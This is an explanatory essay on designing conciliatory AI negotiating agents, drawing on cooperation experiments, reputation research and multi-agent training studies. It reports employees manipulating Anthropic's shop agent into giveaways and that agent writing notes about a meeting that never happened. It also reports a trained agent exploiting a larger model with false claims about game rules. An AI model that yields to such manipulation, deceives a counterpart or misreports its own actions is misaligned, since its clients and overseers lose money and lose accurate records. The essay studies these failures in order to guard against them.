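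The two experiments probably had different results because GPT-5.2 met the same person again and could retaliate, while the GPT-4 agents never met anyone twice. In a one-off deal, an agent should therefore not expect people to reciprocate because it is charming and reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agents' success partly to occasional broken promises to cooperate, which students may have taken as a sign that cooperation had to be mutual. A client should not have its agent copy this. The agent can convey the same message honestly by promising less and saying what its further cooperation depends on.

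### Guilt, harm and retaliation

People may exploit a machine because they feel less guilt toward it, think nobody is harmed, or don't expect it to retaliate. Each reason calls for a different remedy, so it matters which is true.

Fear of retaliation cannot explain the gap in the Trust game, because the game ended with the second player's choice, so even a human partner could not retaliate. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) studied retaliation in a longer game in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds, deciding how many tokens to put into a shared fund that grew by 60% and was split equally. Every player was human, but the researchers told some that their partners were machines. The table shows how much less those people contributed.

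| What players could do after each round | Shortfall in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also pay to do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The threat of punishment made people contribute more, but by about the same amount whether they believed their partners were people or machines, so the shortfall remained. It disappeared only when players could both reward and punish. Based on an unplanned analysis, Makovi and colleagues suggest that people who received rewards from supposed machines started giving less to see whether the rewards would continue, and that the threat of punishment stopped this. Players used fewer than one in twenty of their chances to punish, so the threat seems to have mattered more than the punishment itself. The last two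 intervals in the table overlap, though, and another experiment might find a smaller benefit from combining reward and punishment.

Consistent with Osgood's rule against mixing promises with threats, adding punishments to rewards gained nothing when people believed their partners were human, but when they believed their partners were machines, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens over having just one. The valve buyer's agent might therefore do well to say at the outset that it will answer a concession with a larger one, and that it will withdraw the 45-day terms if the supplier adds a surcharge. The client must let the agent carry out both.

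A better-supported cause is the idea that nobody is harmed. In the Japanese experiments, the AI's points benefited no one, so players who took them were arguably right to feel that there was no victim. Makovi and colleagues also told some people that only one or two of their three partners were machines, and these people contributed as much as those in all-human groups. The presence of one other person who stood to lose seems to have been enough to keep contributions at that level. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, a 2026 study, likewise concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how members behave, not on whether they are human or AI.

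An agent could therefore name whoever bears the loss, but naming a company may not be enough. In a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, American players still exploited the AI in the Trust game after being told it was earning money for an institution. Naming a human beneficiary may not fully solve the problem either. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which players became less trusting, fair and cooperative when an AI made decisions on a person's behalf. The valve buyer could have its purchasing manager sign the announcement and take the supplier's calls. That would be truthful, since the manager is responsible for the cost, and it would give the supplier a person to deal with.

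Guilt is the hardest of the three to use. Americans reported less guilt after exploiting an AI than after exploiting a human, but they reported it after choosing, and the scores cover only those who chose to exploit. The people who would have felt guiltiest had presumably cooperated. Americans also reported little guilt on average after exploiting humans, so guilt may explain only a small part of the behavior. Designers have tried giving machines faces and emotional expressions, with little effect according to Wang and colleagues, and an agent's client couldn't support a claim that the agent felt hurt.

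In the Stag Hunt, people readily cooperated with an AI when cooperating was also best for themselves. This suggests that if the agent asks for something that saves the supplier money, such as fewer and larger deliveries, it matters much less whether the supplier feels it owes a machine anything.

### Should the agent admit what it is?

A client might prefer to let the supplier think a person wrote the offer. In the American Trust game, passing as human would have raised a first player's average from 24 points to 53, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bots also did better when presented as human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* reports the researchers' view that society will have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency.

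The case for transparency is strong in a negotiation. The disguise works only because the supplier would have chosen differently had it known the truth, so the agent is hiding something that matters to the supplier's decision. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for "a right to know in most situations", and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A supplier that cuts its price by $80,000 a year because it believes it is repaying a person's kindness could fairly claim material harm.

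Deception is also a poor basis for GRIT, which depends on convincing a suspicious counterpart that friendly acts are sincere. Suppose an agent gains 29 points now by hiding that it is a machine, as in the Trust game, and that discovery would end mutual cooperation worth 40 points a round more than stopping. With ten rounds left, hiding loses points on average if the chance of discovery is above about 7%. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine may start to exploit humans as well.

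If the client says nothing in order to keep the supplier guessing, its silence has the same purpose as a lie. Silence is a tempting compromise because, according to Petrova, people who are unsure whether an AI is involved behave normally, but it may not even help a generous agent. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment after telling students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the always-cooperative agents still drew less cooperation than people did.

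An agent also seems to lose less cooperation by disclosing that it is an AI than it did in 2019. Anwar and Georgalos's players knew from the start that they were dealing with an AI, and once they could talk to it, they cooperated with it at least as much as with each other. The valve buyer's agent can say in its first message that it is software, name the manager it works for, and explain what it will do if the supplier responds and what it will do otherwise.

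## What changes when goodwill is built into an agent?

Kennedy's pledge of June 1963 was a single act aimed at one main counterpart. An agent that makes conciliatory moves for a company has a disposition, meaning a standing tendency, to make them. The company sets the policy once, through instructions, training or code, and the agent applies it to every counterpart. Besides judging whether one concession is worth the risk, the company has to consider what suppliers will do once they know that its agent makes such concessions.

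### Probing and copies

A supplier that wants to know how much a human buyer will concede has to spend weeks finding out, and may annoy the buyer in the process. A software buyer is easier to test. The supplier can stay silent and count the concessions, or reword the same plea until it works.

When the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, employees exploited the agent's eagerness to please. In the first phase, Anthropic reports, they talked it into numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models were much better at ordinary business but still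 too eager to please when employees set out to exploit them. These customers were partly playing, so they may have tried stranger tricks than a supplier would, but a supplier has more money at stake.

Every copy of an agent shares its weaknesses. A plea that gets a supplier $500 from a human buyer could cost the client $1.5 million if it works on an agent that handles 3,000 contracts. Suppliers can also compare notes until the agent's policy is common knowledge. If the policy is to make two free concessions and then stop, a sensible opportunist will take both without replying.

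A generous policy also affects who negotiates with the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 suppliers would copy the agent's moves and 80 would always defect. The chance p of meeting a copier is then 20%, well above the 10.5% at which an opening breaks even with ten rounds left. But defectors may find the agent so profitable that each starts five negotiations for every one a copier starts. Then only 20 of 420 negotiations involve a copier, p is below 5%, and the same opening loses money.

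### What forgetting costs

If the agent makes free concessions in a fraction f of its rounds and otherwise defects, a supplier that always defects averages 1 + 4f points a round, as it does against generous tit-for-tat. Constant defection therefore beats mutual cooperation only if f is above one half, though alternating between cooperation and defection does so at a lower f. Few clients would accept free concessions in half of all rounds, so f seems likely to stay well below one half.

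It disappears if the agent has no memory between encounters. Suppose each negotiation lasts two rounds, and the agent always opens with two cooperative moves before copying the supplier's last move. If the agent forgets the supplier afterwards, every round is a free concession and f is 1. A supplier that comes back each month and always defects gets 5 in every round, while the agent gets nothing.

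An agent that remembered would make its two free concessions only once. Over k meetings, f would be 2 out of 2k rounds, or 1/k.

| Two-round meetings so far | Defector's average, agent forgets | Defector's average, agent remembers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.4 |

With memory, constant defection is worse than cooperation from the third meeting on, but without memory, defection is better no matter how many times the two sides meet.

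Longer negotiations partly protect a forgetful agent. A constant defector averages 1 + 8/m points per round over m rounds, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation if m is above four. But a supplier could defect only twice in a ten-round negotiation, in the first round, which the agent overlooks, and in the last, which the agent forgets. It would earn 34 points instead of the 30 from steady cooperation, and the agent would earn 24.

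### New names

Memory helps only if the agent can recognize the supplier. A supplier with a bad record may come back under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. When new names are easy to get, people have to distrust newcomers until they earn trust, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). An agent that gives every newcomer an opening concession is trusting them before they have earned it.

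Software can take on new names very easily. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 per person.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when reputation keeps an agent honest even though the agent can abandon its identity. Cheating is profitable if the immediate gain exceeds the value of the lost reputation plus the cost of starting again. A good reputation gives an agent more to lose, but it also attracts bigger orders, which increase what the agent can steal. A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct makes cheating less attractive, though it makes honest business more expensive. In the two-round example, a supplier earns 10 points by cheating under a new name and 6 by cooperating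 under its own, so a new name would have to cost at least 4 points to remove the gain from cheating.

Payment records may be harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by whether chains of payments connect them to businesses the buyer already trusts. It uses records of 66 million payments by software agents, and estimates that manipulating the ratings would cost an attacker 20% of what the buyers spent. Those payments averaged about nine cents, so the result may not hold for contracts worth millions, where an attacker could afford to spend much more.

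The valve buyer's problem is easier, because a supplier with a factory, a tax number and a bank account can't easily take on a new identity. The agent should keep its records by legal entity and give each entity at most one unearned opening concession. If it can't identify the owner of a software seller, it should ask for a deposit or let the seller concede first.

### How much the model should see

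Showing a language model more of a repeated game's history can make it less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. With no history, the models tended to defect. A short history helped, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then fell as the history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

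An old defection stays in a long record and seems to keep provoking new ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real record with an invented cooperative one of the same length, much of the cooperation came back, so length alone did not cause the drop in cooperation.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may make longer histories more damaging to cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) compared seven families of small models at three stages of training. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models that had only learned to predict text. The drop was about 8 points after training on example answers and 11 after further tuning on preferences or rewards, and companies deploy models from these later stages.

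An agent can keep a complete record in a database and show the model only a short summary, such as the balance of concessions and the last few moves. The supplier's past conduct still counts, and the model doesn't have to reread every past dispute. These experiments used fairly small models playing against copies of themselves, so a client should test both versions on its own agent.

### Who pays for generosity

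A human buyer who gives away an employer's money may lose a bonus or a job, but an agent loses nothing, so its client bears the cost and may not notice it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents could make deals without approval. In two of four parallel markets, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

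For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

Telling the agents to negotiate aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers set higher asking prices, but once Anthropic controlled for this, the instructions had no significant effect on the prices they got. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. A client therefore can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to control how much its agent concedes.

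### Why a known disposition can be more credible

Being easy to study also helps an agent whose policy is sound. A supplier that receives one friendly offer has to guess whether the buyer is sincere, desperate or setting a trap. A supplier that has dealt with the agent fifty times, or has heard from others that have, can see that the agent returns concessions and stops making them when it gets nothing back, and can work out its own best reply. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, for example, constant defection earns 14 points (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while constant cooperation earns 30.

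Observing an agent's behavior provides weaker evidence than the proof two programs get by reading each other's code, but it works on software that nobody can read. But the client can change the agent's policy overnight. Suppliers learn little from a year-long record if the client replaced the model last week, so a client that wants credit for its agent's record should announce such changes.

Knowing who the other player is doesn't guarantee cooperation. Weis and colleagues trained networks that learned to cooperate when they had to work out whom they were facing, but ended in mutual defection when they were told. But both sides in that experiment were still learning, so knowing an opponent's identity did little to help an agent predict what it would do later. A fixed policy that rewards cooperation gives the other side consistent behavior to respond to.

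### Training an agent to return goodwill

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train such a policy. They used three repeated games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the valve table (5, 3, 1 and 0). The researchers called the moves A and B, so that models would not simply recall the famous game.
- In Split No-Comm, two agents each said how many hats, books and balls they wanted. They knew what each item was worth to both sides but could not talk.
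- In Trust-and-Split, they divided coins after exchanging messages. A coin was worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and neither knew at first which was which.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if it brought the agent more reward than usual, and it treats the other player as fixed. Several open models trained this way all became greedy, and in the prisoner's dilemma each ended up with 1 point a round.

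The researchers then trained a small greedy agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, set to low thinking effort. After about 50 training steps, the small agent began to exploit the larger model. In Trust-and-Split, each player's rock, paper or scissors hand determined who valued the coins more. The greedy agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for the coins, and the larger model agreed. A similar attack on GPT-5 nano worked in the one run they tried, which cost about $300 in usage fees.

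To avoid producing greedy agents, they adapted a method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. The advantage of a move is how much better things turned out after it than they usually do from that position. Let Aₜ be the advantage of the agent's move in round t for the agent itself, and Bₜ the counterpart's advantage in that round. Ordinary learning gives the move a credit of Aₜ. Advantage Alignment gives it

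Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

The bracket measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent. γ, a number just below 1, makes older rounds count less, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The agent gets credit for moves that benefit the counterpart if earlier rounds went well, and for moves that hurt the counterpart if they went badly.

The next table uses β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. The advantages are invented. The bracketed term is +3 after good rounds and −3 after bad ones.

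| Move | Agent's advantage | Counterpart's advantage | Ordinary credit | Credit after good rounds | Credit after bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1.7 | −3.7 |
| Defect | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1.7 | +3.7 |

Ordinary learning favors defection regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. With the extra term, the agent learns to cooperate after good rounds and defect after bad ones, which is close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues derived the term by assuming that the counterpart also tends to choose whatever raises its own score. If the agent is generous only when the counterpart has treated it well, the counterpart scores higher by treating it well. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, with one extra term for each counterpart.

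The method raised the average score in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to 2.96 points per round when agents played others of the same type. The table below shows average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained the cooperators to maximize the two players' combined score and the greedy agents by ordinary learning.

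| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are the clearest example of unconditional built-in goodwill. They earned 49.9 each with each other, almost the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy agents. The Advantage Alignment agents earned somewhat less among themselves but lost very little to greedy agents. The Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of the cooperators, so an agent that never retaliates may lose out even to a counterpart that would have cooperated with a firmer partner.

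The best evidence that a known disposition can draw cooperation comes from a further test, in which the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent used ordinary learning, the same method that had produced greedy agents. It could probe the frozen agent freely, but it found no profitable way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all the successes used one family of models, Qwen-2.5. Training on another model, Olmo 3, broke down in all three attempts. The training also needs the other side's scores, which a real supplier would not provide, so a client would have to train its agent in simulated negotiations. Instructing a model to play tit-for-tat requires no training, but it produced the right behavior only in the prisoner's dilemma, not in the two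 richer games.

### When the other side steers the learning

Some agents keep learning from their negotiations. Opponent shaping means acting to influence what such an agent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with two copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2b, in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent scored 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

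The ordinary learner updated itself after every block of 20 rounds to raise its score in that block. The shaper kept a running count of outcomes across five blocks and updated itself only at the end, to raise its total score over all five, so it could learn how its behavior in one block changed the other agent in the next.

Two ordinary learners each ended up earning 1 point a round. A shaper ended up earning 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, far less than the opponent would have earned by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. It cut its cooperation faster against opponents that were more cooperative at the start.

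An agent that updates itself after every negotiation could learn to give more and more to a supplier that rewards it less and less. Freezing the agent prevents this, but it did not protect GPT-OSS-120B, because that model's fixed habits were easy to exploit. It is safer to freeze a policy that already retaliates and change it only after someone has reviewed the results across many suppliers.

Shaping can also benefit both sides. In a Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners usually failed to cooperate and averaged 1.30 points a round. With a shaper present, both players averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper given a bonus for mutual cooperation taught the other agent to cooperate, and that agent earned 2.86 instead of 1. So whether shaping builds or destroys trust depends on what the shaper's owner rewards.

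### What the agent may give away

A client should decide in advance how much its agent can concede, and enforce the limit outside the model. Anthropic had a second agent supervise its shopkeeper agent. The supervisor cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale. It also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared blind spots. Making the shopkeeper follow a procedure before quoting a price worked much better.

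The budget should therefore cover everything that costs the client money, including credits, refunds and faster payment, so that the agent can't replace one form of generosity with another. It also needs a limit for each supplier and a total limit across all of them. The valve client allowed $20,000 a year in unreturned concessions to one supplier. With 40 suppliers on the same terms, the client could lose $800,000 a year. If it can afford to lose only $200,000, it can make one $5,000 opening to each of the 40 suppliers, or a full series of four openings to each of ten suppliers.

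The stopping rule should depend on the balance of concessions. If the rule instead stopped the agent after several silences, a supplier could easily get around it by returning $500 for every $5,000 the agent concedes. The log below tracks the balance, with each concession valued by what it costs or saves the client in a year.

| Date | Concession | Client gives | Supplier returns | Unreturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
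| 1 March | Payment within 45 days | $5,000 | – | $5,000 |
| 1 April | Larger batches | $5,000 | – | $10,000 |
| 18 April | Faster deliveries | – | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 May | Guaranteed minimum order | $8,000 | – | $11,000 |

When the last column reaches $20,000, the software should block further concessions until the supplier returns something or a named person raises the limit. The agent can announce this rule but should keep the size of the budget private, because a supplier that knew $20,000 was available could wait for all of it.

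The program that carries out the concessions should write the log, because a model's own account may be wrong. During the first phase of the shop, Anthropic found that the agent's notes described a meeting with company security that never happened.
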